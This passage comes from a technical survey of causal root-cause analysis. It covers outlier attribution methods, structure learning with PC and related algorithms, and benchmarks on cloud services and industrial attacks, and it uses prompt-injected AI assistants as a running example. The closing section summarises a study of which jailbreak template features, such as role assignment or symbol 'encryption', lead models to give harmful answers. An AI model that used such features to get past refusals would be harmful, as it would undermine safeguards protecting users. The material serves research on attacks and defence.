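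The connection between the database and the page can also fail, for example because a router malfunctions. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives every arrow a weight with its own noise. In the web page example, the equation becomes Y = W × X + N, where W is normally close to 1.

If W jumps to 1.5 on a day when X is 2, the page is slower by 1, just as it would be if N were 1. One observation isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but a batch can be, because a faulty link adds more delay when the database is slower, while a fault in the page adds the same delay on average however slow the database is. The method, called BIGEN, refits the weights to a batch of abnormal observations, then attributes the change in each weight to the link and what remains to the variable.

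BIGEN uses a technique called integrated gradients, which also avoids averaging over all orders. It moves the noise terms in small steps from normal values to the observed ones and adds up how strongly the target's score responds to each term along the way. The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the graph, whereas for exact Shapley values it roughly doubles with each additional noise term. In the timing tests, the Shapley calculation took over two hours once there were more than 20 variables, while BIGEN took less than a minute with about 200 variables upstream of the target.

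Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the true causes are nearer the top of the list. All three tests used simulated faults and gave every method the correct graph.

| Test | Variables, Shapley | Variables, BIGEN | Links, Shapley | Links, BIGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 0.815 | 0.898 | 0.820 | 0.938 |
| Cloud service | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.778 | 0.924 |
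| Supply chain | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.927 | 0.980 |

On the cloud service and the supply chain, BIGEN does better only at finding faults in links. That comparison favours BIGEN because the Shapley method doesn't score links, so Nguyen and colleagues derived link scores by multiplying the scores of the two variables each link connects. They also generated the random graphs from the same kind of equations that BIGEN assumes.

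### Whether anomalies weaken as they spread

If anomalies always weakened downstream, the most extreme variable would be the root cause after all. Janzing and colleagues prove a limited version of this:

P(S(Y) ≥ c + Δ | S(X) ≥ c) ≤ e^(−Δ)

When the database scores at least 3.8, the probability that the page scores at least 6.8 is at most 5 per cent, because scores of 6.8 or more are one-twentieth as common as scores of 3.8 or more. The rule allows small increases, such as the page's score of 4.1. It also holds if X is the effect and Y the cause, so it cannot be used to tell which way the arrow points.

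In the published version of the paper by Okati and colleagues, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) prove that weak anomalies are unlikely to cause stronger ones in polytrees, which are graphs with at most one path between any two variables. With more than one path, the rule can fail. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, give this example, in which X₁ and both E terms are standard normal:

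X₂ = 2X₁ + E₂

X₃ = X₁ − X₂ + E₃

X₁ affects X₃ directly and through X₂, and the two effects partly cancel. Suppose that someone pushes X₂ up by 6 while everything else stays at its average. X₂ is then 2.7 standard deviations from its mean, but X₃ is 3.5 from its own, because the push has upset the usual cancellation. The effect is more extreme than its root cause. (Ebtekar and colleagues give variances of 3 and 2 for X₂ and X₃. Their equations imply 5 and 3, which are the values used here, and the conclusion is the same.)

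The conditional score still finds the root cause, because X₂ is 6 standard deviations from the value that X₁ predicts. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a general rule of this kind: if only one mechanism misbehaved, no variable is more anomalous than that mechanism was, given its inputs. Their measure of anomaly is the randomness deficiency,

δ(x) = −log P(x) − K(x | P)

K(x | P) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given a description of the distribution P. A value is anomalous if its shortest description is much shorter than its probability would suggest. No algorithm can compute K in general, and the rule holds only up to a constant, so the theorem can guide the design of practical scores but cannot be applied directly.

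Ebtekar and colleagues approximated K with file compression in a small experiment. In a chain of four variables, each variable was the previous one plus a random ten-digit number. At the root cause, the added number had only one nonzero digit, so nearly all the digits of the input stayed the same. No variable had an unusual value, but compression revealed the repeated digits and identified the root cause in all 100 runs.

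The theorem also requires that an input have no special relation to the mechanism that receives it. An adversarial example violates this requirement because someone chose it for its downstream effect, so an ordinary-looking value can produce an extreme result. The strongest anomaly is therefore a poor guide to the origin when the cause may be deliberate.

### Following the gradient back to normal

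BIGEN assumes linear relationships and normally distributed noise. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions and lets the spread of the noise depend on a variable's parents. Its method, SIREN, learns the slope of the log probability of the noise, then follows that slope from the observed values back towards normal ones, adding up each noise term's contribution. The second step doesn't need the original training data, which helps when the data are private.

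The 2026 tests also included two simpler strategies for ranking variables as suspected causes. One ranks them by how far each is from its own average. The other, called CIRCA, ranks them by how far each is from the value predicted from its parents. The results are average NDCG in per cent, and the supply-chain column averages the scores for the four list lengths in the paper.

| Method | Random graphs | Cloud service | Supply chain |
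|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 84.2 |
| BIGEN | 75.7 | 89.4 | 62.5 |
| Shapley division | 58.6 | 92.2 | 70.6 |
| Distance from the parents' prediction | 73.1 | 72.3 | 74.3 |
| Distance from own average | 41.6 | 43.8 | 62.2 |

Choosing the most extreme variable as the cause was the worst strategy in all three tests. Comparing each variable with the value predicted from its parents did much better, and on the random graphs it matched SIREN at identifying the first cause, with both at about 83 per cent. SIREN did better on the second and third causes. An operator who expects a single root cause may therefore gain little from the more elaborate methods.

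The ranking of the other methods depends heavily on the simulation. The Shapley method ties with SIREN on the cloud service, where the relationships are linear. BIGEN scored 0.890 for variables in the supply chain simulation in 2024, but in the 2026 version, where the noise no longer has a constant spread, it does no better than picking the most extreme variable as the cause. Anyone choosing a method for a real system would need to know which simulation the system resembles.

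### Errors of a forecasting model

These methods can also explain a machine-learning model's mistakes if the graph includes the model's error as a variable. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) does this for forecasting models. Its graph contains the model's inputs, the quantity it should predict, and the difference between prediction and outcome. The method learns the arrows from data, fits an equation for each variable, and uses the Shapley method to divide the error's outlier score among the variables.

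In their main demonstration, Yokoyama and colleagues used one input, X₁, that influences a second, X₂, which influences the target. They added a large disturbance to X₁, let it spread, and recorded the forecasting model's error. Across 50 such cases, their method identified X₁ as the main cause. Five existing methods that ignore the causal relationships, including the popular LIME, almost never did and mostly identified X₂ instead. The researchers explain that X₂ alone is enough to predict the target, so it matters most to the forecast. But X₂ had only passed on the disturbance, so replacing its sensor would not have fixed the problem.

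In further tests, the Shapley division struggled when the disturbance was smaller than the ordinary noise, and when the disturbed variable had almost no effect on the target. The second case is hardly a failure of the method, because a variable that barely affects the target is not a good explanation for the target's behaviour, even if the experimenters added the disturbance there.

Yokoyama and colleagues also tested the method on graphs with one, two or three false arrows added. Accuracy stayed at about 66 per cent for the smallest disturbance, 85 for the middle one and 99 for the largest. Added arrows are an easy test, because the fitted equation can give them weights near zero. They did not test missing or reversed arrows, which do more harm, as the database example shows.

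The method was then applied to a model that forecasts the flow of water into the Taisetsu Dam in Japan one hour ahead. For the five largest errors, it ranked soil water at two points on the river upstream of the dam as the most likely causes. LIME ranked a point elsewhere first. The upstream answer is more plausible, but nobody knows the true cause, and choosing the inputs furthest from their averages gave the same top two.

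The graph in these tests includes the forecasting model's inputs and outputs but none of its internal parts. If a faulty update had damaged the model itself, the method could at best attribute the error to the error variable's own noise. An engineer would then know to stop looking at the inputs, but not what was wrong with the model.

### Explaining the alarm or explaining the plant

LIME is a feature attribution technique, which means it measures how much each input influenced a model's output. Security teams can apply such techniques to an anomaly detector to see which measurements set off the alarm. SHAP, another popular feature attribution technique, also uses Shapley values, but its players are the detector's inputs, whereas the causal method's players are the noise terms of the system that the detector watches. If an attacker closes a valve and a tank overflows, feature attribution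 may correctly identify the tank's level as what triggered the alarm without showing that the attack began at the valve.

In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), Fung, Zeng and Bauer tested how well such techniques locate attacks on industrial control systems. They used 156 manipulations of single sensors or actuators (devices that act on the process, such as valves and pumps). Operators had staged 67 of the manipulations on real water systems in Singapore, and Fung and colleagues produced the other 89 in a simulated chemical plant. The detectors predict the next value of every measurement and raise an alarm when the prediction errors are too large.

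The simplest way to locate an attack is to assume that it manipulated the measurement with the largest prediction error at the time of the alarm. An earlier study reported success using a short list of such measurements for eight out of ten attacks, on a data set that contains 32 attacks. In a larger test, the top-ranked measurement was the manipulated one in only 8 to 39 per cent of detected attacks, depending on the detector.

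Feature attribution did no better at that moment. The table gives the manipulated measurement's average position as a fraction of the whole list, so 0.10 means a tenth of the way down. The ranges cover three neural-network detectors. Saliency maps and LEMNA are also attribution techniques.

| Method | When the alarm sounds | With data from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Largest prediction error | 0.14–0.19 | 0.15–0.18 |
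| Saliency map | 0.22–0.26 | 0.15–0.19 |
| SHAP | 0.19–0.22 | 0.14–0.17 |
| LEMNA | 0.24–0.25 | 0.08–0.11 |

Timing explains much of the difference. In one attack, the intruder falsified a chemical sensor, but the sensor's prediction error was too small to raise the alarm. The alarm sounded more than 100 seconds later, after part of the plant had shut down in response and many other measurements had drifted. An alarm can also come too early, when most of the detector's recent data are still normal. LEMNA does best with a window of data that starts exactly when the attack does, but an operator doesn't know when the attack began.

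The rankings also depend on the type of device. With this ideal timing, LEMNA gave manipulated actuators with a continuous range an average rank of 0.03, but those with only a few settings, such as an on-off valve, averaged 0.25 to 0.29. Ranking by prediction error worked better for sensors than for actuators. Fung and colleagues therefore combined three methods and gave the attribution techniques more weight for actuators. The combination beat each individual method, even when the starting time was unknown, and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

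Seven people who work with such systems also rated how useful an imperfect list would be. They gave 4.3 out of 5 to a list of ten measurements that omits the manipulated one in 5 per cent of attacks, 2.9 to one that omits it in 20 per cent, and 1.6 to one that omits it in 40 per cent. Ranking measurements by the neural-network detectors' prediction errors left the manipulated one out of the top ten in about 30 per cent of attacks, so these people would probably not have found that ranking very useful.

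Fung and colleagues did not run a causal method on the same attacks, so their results do not show that one would have done better. A causal method would first need a graph of the plant, and feedback in control systems creates cycles in that graph. For example, a controller reads the tank's level and adjusts the valve that fills the tank. Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, offer a partial way to handle such cycles in linear systems. Without knowing the graph, they can narrow the search to the true root causes and any of their parents that lie on a cycle with them. The disturbance must be strong and must spread through the system's normal equations. An attacker who falsifies several measurements at once could break the second condition.

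## Learning the network from security data

Most methods for tracing an anomaly to its origin need a causal graph, and few engineers have a complete one. They can ask experts for one, as the floodgate researchers did, or try to learn it from logs. Learning a Bayesian network means estimating its conditional probability tables and, if the arrows are unknown, finding them too. Finding the arrows, called structure learning, is much harder than estimating the tables.

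### Filling in the tables

When an analyst knows the network's arrows and has complete records, estimating a probability table is mostly counting. For example, to estimate the probability of abnormal output from an AI assistant given a faulty update and no injected instruction, the analyst calculates the share of sessions with those conditions in which the output was abnormal.

Counting gives poor estimates when attacks are rare. The central node of the floodgate network had eight yes-or-no parents, so its table covered 256 combinations of parent values. If a company had records of 100 attacks and these fell on the combinations at random, about 173 combinations would have no attacks. For each of those, counting would put the probability of an attack at zero, and no later evidence could raise it. If a combination had no recorded technical failures either, counting would give no estimate at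 all.

An analyst can reduce this problem by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from earlier cases. Suppose the expert's estimate is 0.24 and the analyst gives it the weight of ten cases. If two of the next three incidents turn out to be attacks, the new estimate is (2.4 + 2) / (10 + 3), or 0.34, where counting alone would give 0.67. The analyst can also assume a rule such as the noisy-OR. The floodgate rule needs only nine numbers, so all 100 attacks would help to estimate them, but the estimates would be only as accurate as the rule.

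### The PC algorithm on four variables

The best-known way to learn the arrows is the PC algorithm, which uses tests of independence. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), Spirtes and Glymour introduced it in 1991.

Suppose a company records four yes-or-no facts about each session with its assistant: an injected instruction (A), a faulty update (U), abnormal output (M) and a customer's complaint (C). In reality, A and U are independent causes of M, and M causes C. With enough data, PC recovers this graph in six steps:

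1. It joins every pair of variables with an undirected line, which makes six lines.
2. It tests each pair for independence. Injected instructions are equally common with and without a faulty update, so it removes the line between A and U.
3. It repeats the tests with one other variable held fixed. Among sessions with abnormal output, complaints are equally common with and without an injected instruction, and the same holds among sessions with normal output. PC therefore removes the line between A and C, and likewise the one between U and C.
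4. It repeats the tests with two other variables held fixed. The lines A–M, U–M and M–C survive.
5. It looks for unconnected variables with a shared neighbour. A and U share M, and they were independent when M was not held fixed. If M were a link in a chain between them, or their common cause, they would have been dependent. M must therefore be their common effect, and both arrows point to it.
6. It orients the remaining line. If C caused M, then A and C would also be independent causes of M, and PC would not have had to hold M fixed to separate them. The arrow therefore runs from M to C.

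### Why a chain has no direction in the data

PC can orient the arrows into M because a common effect leaves a distinctive pattern: its causes are independent until someone conditions on it. A chain leaves no such pattern. Let X be a visit to a malicious page, Y an instruction in the assistant's working text, and Z abnormal output. Bayes' rule gives

P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y) = P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y)

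The three expressions belong to the chain from X to Z, the chain from Z to X, and a fork in which Y causes both. All three graphs imply only that X and Z are independent given Y. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent and cannot be distinguished using observational data alone. Without hidden variables, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same cases of two unconnected variables causing a third.

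PC therefore returns a class of graphs and leaves some lines undirected, as *Industrial-Grade Time-Dependent Counterfactual Root Cause Analysis* (2024) points out. An investigator may need the direction of one of those lines to identify the root cause. In the example of the slow database and the slow web page, reversing the arrow moved the root cause from one to the other, and PC cannot determine the arrow's direction from those two variables alone.

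### Cancelling effects and hidden common causes

PC also relies on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Changing one number in the example from Ebtekar and colleagues breaks it:

X₂ = X₁ + E₂

X₃ = X₁ − X₂ + E₃

Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₃ = E₃ − E₂. X₁ and X₃ are independent because the direct effect of X₁ on X₃ cancels its effect through X₂. PC would delete the line between them, treat them as independent causes of X₂, and so reverse the true arrow from X₂ to X₃. Industrial control systems come close to this kind of cancellation by design, because a good controller offsets disturbances. For example, the level in a tank may hardly vary even when the inflow varies a lot.

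A hidden common cause has the opposite effect and adds a line that should not be there. Suppose two cloud services run on the same machine and nobody records the machine's load. Their delays rise together, and no recorded variable explains the correlation, so PC keeps a line between the two delays.

The mistake is sometimes visible in the data. Suppose each service has its own workload, which affects only that service's delay. The first workload is independent of the second delay, so by the reasoning in step 5 an arrow must run from the second delay to the first. The second workload likewise implies an arrow from the first delay to the second. A graph without cycles cannot contain both arrows, and the contradiction is a sign of a hidden common cause. FCI (fast causal inference), a variant of PC, represents the hidden cause as a two-headed arrow between the delays. *Quantum-enhanced causal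 discovery for a small number of samples* (2025) recommends FCI when there may be confounders.

FCI is safer because it draws weaker conclusions. In the four-variable example, if hidden common causes are possible, FCI can rule out abnormal output as a cause of injected instructions or faulty updates. It cannot confirm that the instructions cause the output, because an unrecorded factor might cause both. The only causal arrow it can confirm is the one from abnormal output to complaints, which was not in doubt.

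### Scores and continuous optimisation

Instead of testing independences one at a time, a program can score whole graphs and search for the best. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = log-likelihood − (k / 2) × log n

k is the number of probabilities in the tables and n is the number of records. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, too many to score them all. Greedy equivalence search (GES) repeatedly adds the connection that improves the score most until no addition improves it, then tries removing connections. Markov-equivalent graphs get the same BIC, so this method cannot determine the direction of the connections in a chain either.

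The penalty is severe for rare events. Giving a node eight yes-or-no parents adds 255 probabilities, which lowers the score by 1,174 points with 10,000 records. If the node is an attack that occurs in 1 per cent of records, predicting it perfectly would raise the log-likelihood by only 560, so the search would reject the full set of parents even if they determined every attack.

Continuous optimisation turns the search into a calculation with gradients. In NOTEARS, a matrix W holds a weight for every possible arrow, and the program adjusts all the weights together to predict each variable from the others, under the condition

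trace(exp(W ∘ W)) = d

where W ∘ W is the matrix of squared weights and d is the number of variables. The left side adds up the strengths of all round trips from a variable back to itself, so it exceeds d whenever there is a cycle. *Visual Analysis of Multi-outcome Causal Graphs* (2024) uses a neural-network relative of this method called DAG-GNN.

If the program scores graphs by squared error, a change of units can reverse an arrow. For example, suppose the database's delay has variance 1 and the page adds an independent delay of variance 1. An arrow from database to page leaves a total unexplained variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and the reverse arrow leaves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the program picks the correct arrow. If the page's delay is recorded in a unit twice as large, the totals become 1.25 and 1, and the program picks the wrong arrow. Rescaling both variables to variance 1 makes the totals equal.

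Another method, LiNGAM, breaks such ties by assuming linear equations and noise that is not normally distributed, neither of which PC requires. Under these assumptions, the remaining noise is independent of the input only in the true causal direction.

### What experiments, time and experts add

One intervention can distinguish between graphs that no amount of logging can tell apart. Suppose engineers write an instruction directly into the working text of a test copy of the assistant, and the output changes but the log of page visits does not. Of the three equivalent graphs, only the chain from page to text to output fits both results.

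Time order rules out arrows from later events to earlier ones. The Granger method counts one series of measurements as a cause of another if past values of the first improve forecasts of the second. This can mislead when a hidden cause affects one series sooner than the other. The method also needs frequent measurements, because if a fault spreads in seconds and the monitoring system takes a reading once a minute, everything seems to fail at once.

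Experts can forbid some arrows, such as one from an alarm that nobody acts on to the assistant's output. For cloud services, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, suggest forbidding some arrows in advance or starting from a call graph, which records which service sends requests to which. They warn that graphs made by hand take more work and can contain errors. One easy error is to point the arrows in the same direction as the calls. A slow database delays the page that calls it, so the arrow should run from the database to the page.

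### How often the arrows are wrong

PC's guarantees depend on every test giving the right answer. With few records, a test may miss a weak dependence, and PC then deletes a true connection. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) reports that PC found only 8 of 26 true connections in a student data set with 31 variables and comparatively few records.

More data help only modestly. In *CasualSynth* (2026), PC made 12 errors on ALARM, a standard test network about hospital patients, with 1,000 records and 9 with 10,000. Some of the remaining errors involved variables with more parents than the program could hold fixed at once, so more records could not correct them.

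The original PC algorithm can also give different graphs when someone reorders the variables, because one wrongly deleted line changes which tests come next. A revised version, Stable-PC, addresses this problem in the search for lines between variables. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) instead runs PC on ten reorderings and computes the range of effects that the resulting graphs allow. An investigator could do the same and trust only the conclusions that hold across the range.

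### Rare attacks and incident records

Security data make the network harder to learn because attacks and faults rarely occur together. At the rates originally given for the assistant, 10,000 sessions would include about 100 with injected instructions and 500 with faulty updates, but only about 5 with both. If faulty updates disabled the filter against injected instructions, nearly all the evidence of this would come from those 5 sessions.

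Many companies keep detailed records only when something goes wrong, which distorts the data in a way that more records cannot correct. In the assistant example, injected instructions and faulty updates are independent. Among 1,000 sessions with abnormal output, however, the expected numbers are:

| | Sound update | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| No injected instruction | 33 | 688 |
| Injected instruction | 264 | 15 |

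If the two causes were unrelated in these records, about 196 sessions would have both. Only 15 do, so PC would keep a line between them, and a careless reader might conclude that faulty updates protect against attacks. This is explaining away, which occurs here because every record has abnormal output. In the variant where the update disables the filter, the distortion is reversed, and injected instructions appear more often alongside faulty updates.

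The company can avoid this by also keeping a random sample of normal sessions. If it keeps one in fifty, it has to count each sampled session as fifty when it estimates probabilities or tests independence.

### Doubtful labels and changing systems

Small labelling errors can greatly distort measured rates when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of sessions contain an injected instruction, and analysts find all of them but also mislabel 1 per cent of the clean sessions as attacks. About half of the sessions labelled as attacks are then clean, and the measured rate of abnormal output under attack falls from 0.80 to 0.41. Errors in recording the output also add false lines to the learned network, because attacks and complaints remain correlated even when the recorded output is held fixed.

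Researchers often cannot check the labels against the original data. Perusquía and colleagues note that much reliable data is unavailable for privacy and confidentiality reasons, so researchers use synthetic records or remove identifying details. Perusquía and colleagues also cite the view that traffic is poorly understood before and after an attack begins.

Computer networks keep changing too, and pooling data from different periods can create false dependence. Suppose injected instructions occur in 1 per cent of sessions in spring and 3 per cent in summer, while faulty updates rise from 2 to 10 per cent. The two are independent within each season, but in data pooled equally from both seasons they coincide a third more often than they would if they were independent. The season acts as a hidden common cause. Adding it to the Bayesian network as a variable removes the problem if the analyst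 knows when the change happened.

### Networks learned from traffic

Researchers have nevertheless learned Bayesian networks from traffic data, mostly to detect attacks. In *Evolutive Adversarially-Trained Bayesian Network Autoencoder for Interpretable Anomaly Detection*, Casajús-Setién, Bielza and Larrañaga used UNSW-NB15, a public data set of 2,540,044 traffic records with nine types of attack. They kept 24 variables and used the PC algorithm to learn the arrows from normal records only. They treated a new record as more suspicious the less probable it was under the network.

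This simple network scored 0.9805 for area under the ROC curve, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen attack record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one about 98 per cent of the time. A more elaborate version, trained by making one network imitate data well enough to pass a second network's check, sometimes did better, but its training was too unstable to improve results consistently.

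Learning only from normal traffic avoids the shortage of attack examples, but the resulting network has no node for an attack. It therefore cannot compute the posterior probability of a particular attack, and the researchers merged all nine attack types into a single "anomalous" class. The score is also a poor guide to false alarms in practice, because one record in eight in this data set is an attack, a higher share than in typical network traffic.

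An older experiment came closer to diagnosis by predicting the type of attack. According to *Shallow and Deep Networks Intrusion Detection System* (2017), Bode and colleagues trained a Bayesian network classifier on 490,021 records from KDD Cup'99, a 1990s data set with four kinds of attack. The classifier matched association rules at recognising attempts to overload a service, and beat a genetic algorithm at recognising probes and attacks in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights. But the type of attack is a label for what happened, and a classifier can predict it well from symptoms even if none of the arrows in its network are causal.

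*Intrusion Detection using Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2014) also presents a method for detecting intrusions, but focuses on timing. The network's variables can change at any moment, at rates that depend on the current values of their parents, so the analyst does not have to divide bursts of traffic into equal time slices.

### Nine discovery methods on simulated cloud services

Researchers have tested learned graphs for diagnosis most thoroughly on cloud applications made of many small services. Pham and colleagues first ran nine structure-learning methods on simulated systems with known graphs. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of learned arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect graph. The table gives results for seven of the methods on two kinds of simulation, a random linear system and an imitation of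 a cloud service.

| Method | Linear, 10 variables | Linear, 50 | Cloud, 10 | Cloud, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| FCI | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GES | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Granger | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| NOTEARS variant | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| PCMCI (PC with time lags) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

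Every method did worse on the larger graphs, and the methods were particularly weak at finding the directions of arrows. On the linear system with 10 variables, PC's score rises from 0.49 to 0.65 if direction is ignored. Pham and colleagues also counted missing, extra and reversed arrows. PC made 104 such errors on the linear system with 50 variables. The true graph has 100 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have made only 100.

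Longer recordings helped in most of the simulations, but hardly at all in the imitation cloud service with 50 variables. Tuning the methods' settings mostly helped on the small graphs and made PC worse on the large linear one. Going from 10 to 50 variables made the methods seven to several thousand times slower. With a more flexible independence test, PC took over an hour on average for a graph of 10 variables.

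### Finding the faulty service

Pham and colleagues then tested 21 methods for finding root causes on three demonstration applications: two online shops and Train Ticket, a booking system with 64 services and 212 measurements. They caused the failures themselves by overloading processors, leaking memory, stressing disks, delaying network traffic and dropping packets.

The accuracy figures below are the share of failures in which the faulty service was among the top k suspects, averaged over k from 1 to 5 and over the five faults. The shop is Online Boutique. Some methods need to know when the failure began, so the researchers also tested them with a start time that was 60 seconds late.

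| Method | Shop | Train Ticket | Train Ticket, 60 s late | Seconds per failure, Train Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.07 | – | – |
| PC graph with PageRank | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | 130 |
| RCD | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 12 |
| CausalRCA | 0.82 | 0.25 | – | 1,326 |
| CIRCA | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 3,792 |
| NSigma | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| BARO | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

PageRank, originally a way to rank web pages, here ranks services by their connections in the learned graph. RCD learns many small graphs, treating the failure as an unplanned intervention, and CausalRCA uses DAG-GNN. CIRCA, the parent-prediction method from the SIREN tests, was designed to use a call graph, but none was available, so it ran on a graph learned with PC.

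NSigma and BARO use no graph. They rank measurements by how far each has moved from its normal values, and they were the most accurate methods and by far the fastest. Pham and colleagues developed BARO themselves, but NSigma, which is not theirs, does nearly as well when the starting time is right. Most methods that learned one complete graph and then ranked its nodes were little better than random choice. Pham and colleagues believe they were the first to include the comparison with random choice, and they found the same weakness in figures from earlier papers.

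NSigma performs far worse after a 60-second error because it measures changes in standard deviations, and a late starting time puts abnormal readings into the "normal" sample. Suppose that sample contains ten minutes of normal readings and one minute of a large jump. The standard deviation grows with the jump, so any large jump scores about 3.2, and a huge change at the root cause no longer stands out from a moderate one elsewhere. BARO uses medians and the spread of the middle half of the readings, which hardly change when one reading in eleven is abnormal.

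### Why simulations favour different methods

The success of NSigma seems to contradict the simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, in which distance from a variable's own average was the worst guide to the root cause. NSigma probably succeeds because the injected faults cause large deviations at their source. Overloading a service's processor, for example, pushes its processor reading far above normal, so the most extreme measurement usually belongs to the faulty service.

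Results differ for other simulated faults. RCD scored 0.89 on 10-variable data from a simulator built by its own developers. That simulator changes how a variable depends on its parents, without necessarily producing extreme values. NSigma scored 0.21 on the same data, below the 0.30 for random choice. On the linear simulator, NSigma scored 0.88 and RCD scored 0.28. CausalRCA did well on both shops but scored no more than 0.10 on any simulation. A method's rank in one simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on a real system.

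### Real failures and a larger benchmark

Pham (2026), in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, continued the work with ten real failures whose causes engineers had confirmed, at an internet provider with more than 50 million users. On the same measure, CIRCA scored 0.46, RCD 0.16 and BARO 0.82. Pham's new method, TORAI, scored highest at 0.88. It groups services by how severely they are disturbed and learns a causal graph only within each group.

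TORAI's results indicate that a learned graph may help once something else has narrowed the list of possible causes. The evidence is thin, because TORAI and BARO differed by only one failure out of ten on each measure. TORAI ranked the true cause in its top three in all ten failures and BARO in nine, while BARO ranked it first in seven and TORAI in six.

*RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger public benchmark with 735 injected failures, 11 types of fault and 15 methods for comparison. Most of its data sets add logs and traces, which follow individual requests from service to service. In a first test on Train Ticket, BARO averaged 0.80 using measurements alone, and TraceRCA, which uses traces, averaged 0.77. BARO had a perfect score on disk faults but scored 0.63 on network delays, where TraceRCA scored 0.88. Adding logs and traces raised RCD's score from 0.13 to 0.54 but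 lowered CIRCA's from 0.46 to 0.13.

The benchmark also has 90 failures caused by programming mistakes, such as wrong parameter values. These most resemble a faulty update to an AI assistant, but the published comparison covers only resource and network faults.

### From injected faults to attacks

None of these benchmarks contains an attack, but large graphs should also be hard to learn from attack data, including records of jailbreaks, because the difficulty comes from the number of variables and the amount of data, regardless of what caused the failure. Anyone who proposes a graph learned from such data for diagnosis should compare it with random choice and with a ranking that uses no graph.

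The good results of the graph-free methods are less likely to carry over to attacks. In the attacks on industrial plants that Fung and colleagues studied, the measurement with the largest prediction error was usually not the manipulated one. An intruder's first actions may also be too subtle for anyone to time the start of the attack to within a minute, and an attacker who can corrupt the logs may change the graph learned from them.

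A company with a test copy of its AI assistant could avoid several of these problems by inserting instructions and faulty updates at random and recording normal sessions as well as failures. The data would then include enough sessions with both causes and would no longer be limited to sessions that led to an incident. The company could also learn the direction of the arrows from the inserted causes, at least for the attacks it thought to try.

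## Causes of abnormal output in a single model

When a single model gives an abnormal answer, an investigator can look for the cause in the input or in the model's layers of calculation. Researchers have built graphs of both. Some arrows in these graphs show what would change if someone altered the input or the model, but many only show what tends to occur together.

### Thirty-seven features of a prompt

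In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of jailbreaks in the wording of prompts. They collected 100 templates that disguise a request, force the model into a different task or assign it a role. They put 50 harmful queries into each template and tried the resulting 5,000 prompts on seven language models, for a total of 35,000 attempts.

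The researchers labelled 37 readable features of the prompts, such as the length of the template, the number of steps in the task and whether the prompt gives someone an admirable character. An AI model sorted the answers into five overlapping types: harmful, warning, refusal, guidance and neutral. Its instructions defined harm by Chinese laws and values, including political sensitivities, so "harmful" covers more than dangerous instructions and includes, in one published example, an insult to a celebrity.

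Their method, Causal Analyst, learns a graph of the 37 features and five answer types. A language model encodes each prompt, and DAG-GNN, a neural-network method related to NOTEARS, fits the arrows. In advance, the researchers ruled out arrows between features from different families of attack, required arrows within a family to run from general features to specific ones, and required answers to come after prompts. This left 628 possible arrows.

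| Method | Arrows found | Share of the 628 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 174 | 28% |
| Causal Analyst | 213 | 34% |
| DirectLiNGAM | 381 | 61% |

Causal Analyst's graph contains all of PC's arrows, and DirectLiNGAM's contains all of Causal Analyst's. Pan and colleagues consider their graph the best balance between too few arrows and too many. But nobody knows the true graph, so falling between two other methods isn't evidence of accuracy. PC and DirectLiNGAM are also poor comparisons here because they were not suited to the data as used. Nearly all of the 37 features are discrete, and most record only whether something is present. The researchers ran PC with a test meant for normally distributed measurements, and DirectLiNGAM assumes linear equations with continuous noise.

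The arrows from prompts to answers at least point the right way, because the prompt comes first. Some arrows between features express definitions rather than causes. A prompt that replaces letters with symbols counts as "encryption", so nobody can remove the encryption and keep the symbols. "Encryption" also appears among the direct causes of harmful answers, but an engineer can't add encryption without choosing a kind, and different kinds may have different effects.

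### What 35,000 attempts can show

The experiment's one strength is that it combined every template with every query on every model, so differences between queries or models cannot explain why one template produced more harmful answers than another. The data therefore support causal claims about whole templates.

They are much weaker evidence about the features of those templates. Suppose most templates with an admirable character also have a long background story, because the same people like to write both. The graph could then show the character causing an effect that comes from the story, or from some trick that nobody labelled. More queries or more models would not help, since each template would have the same combination of features in every attempt.

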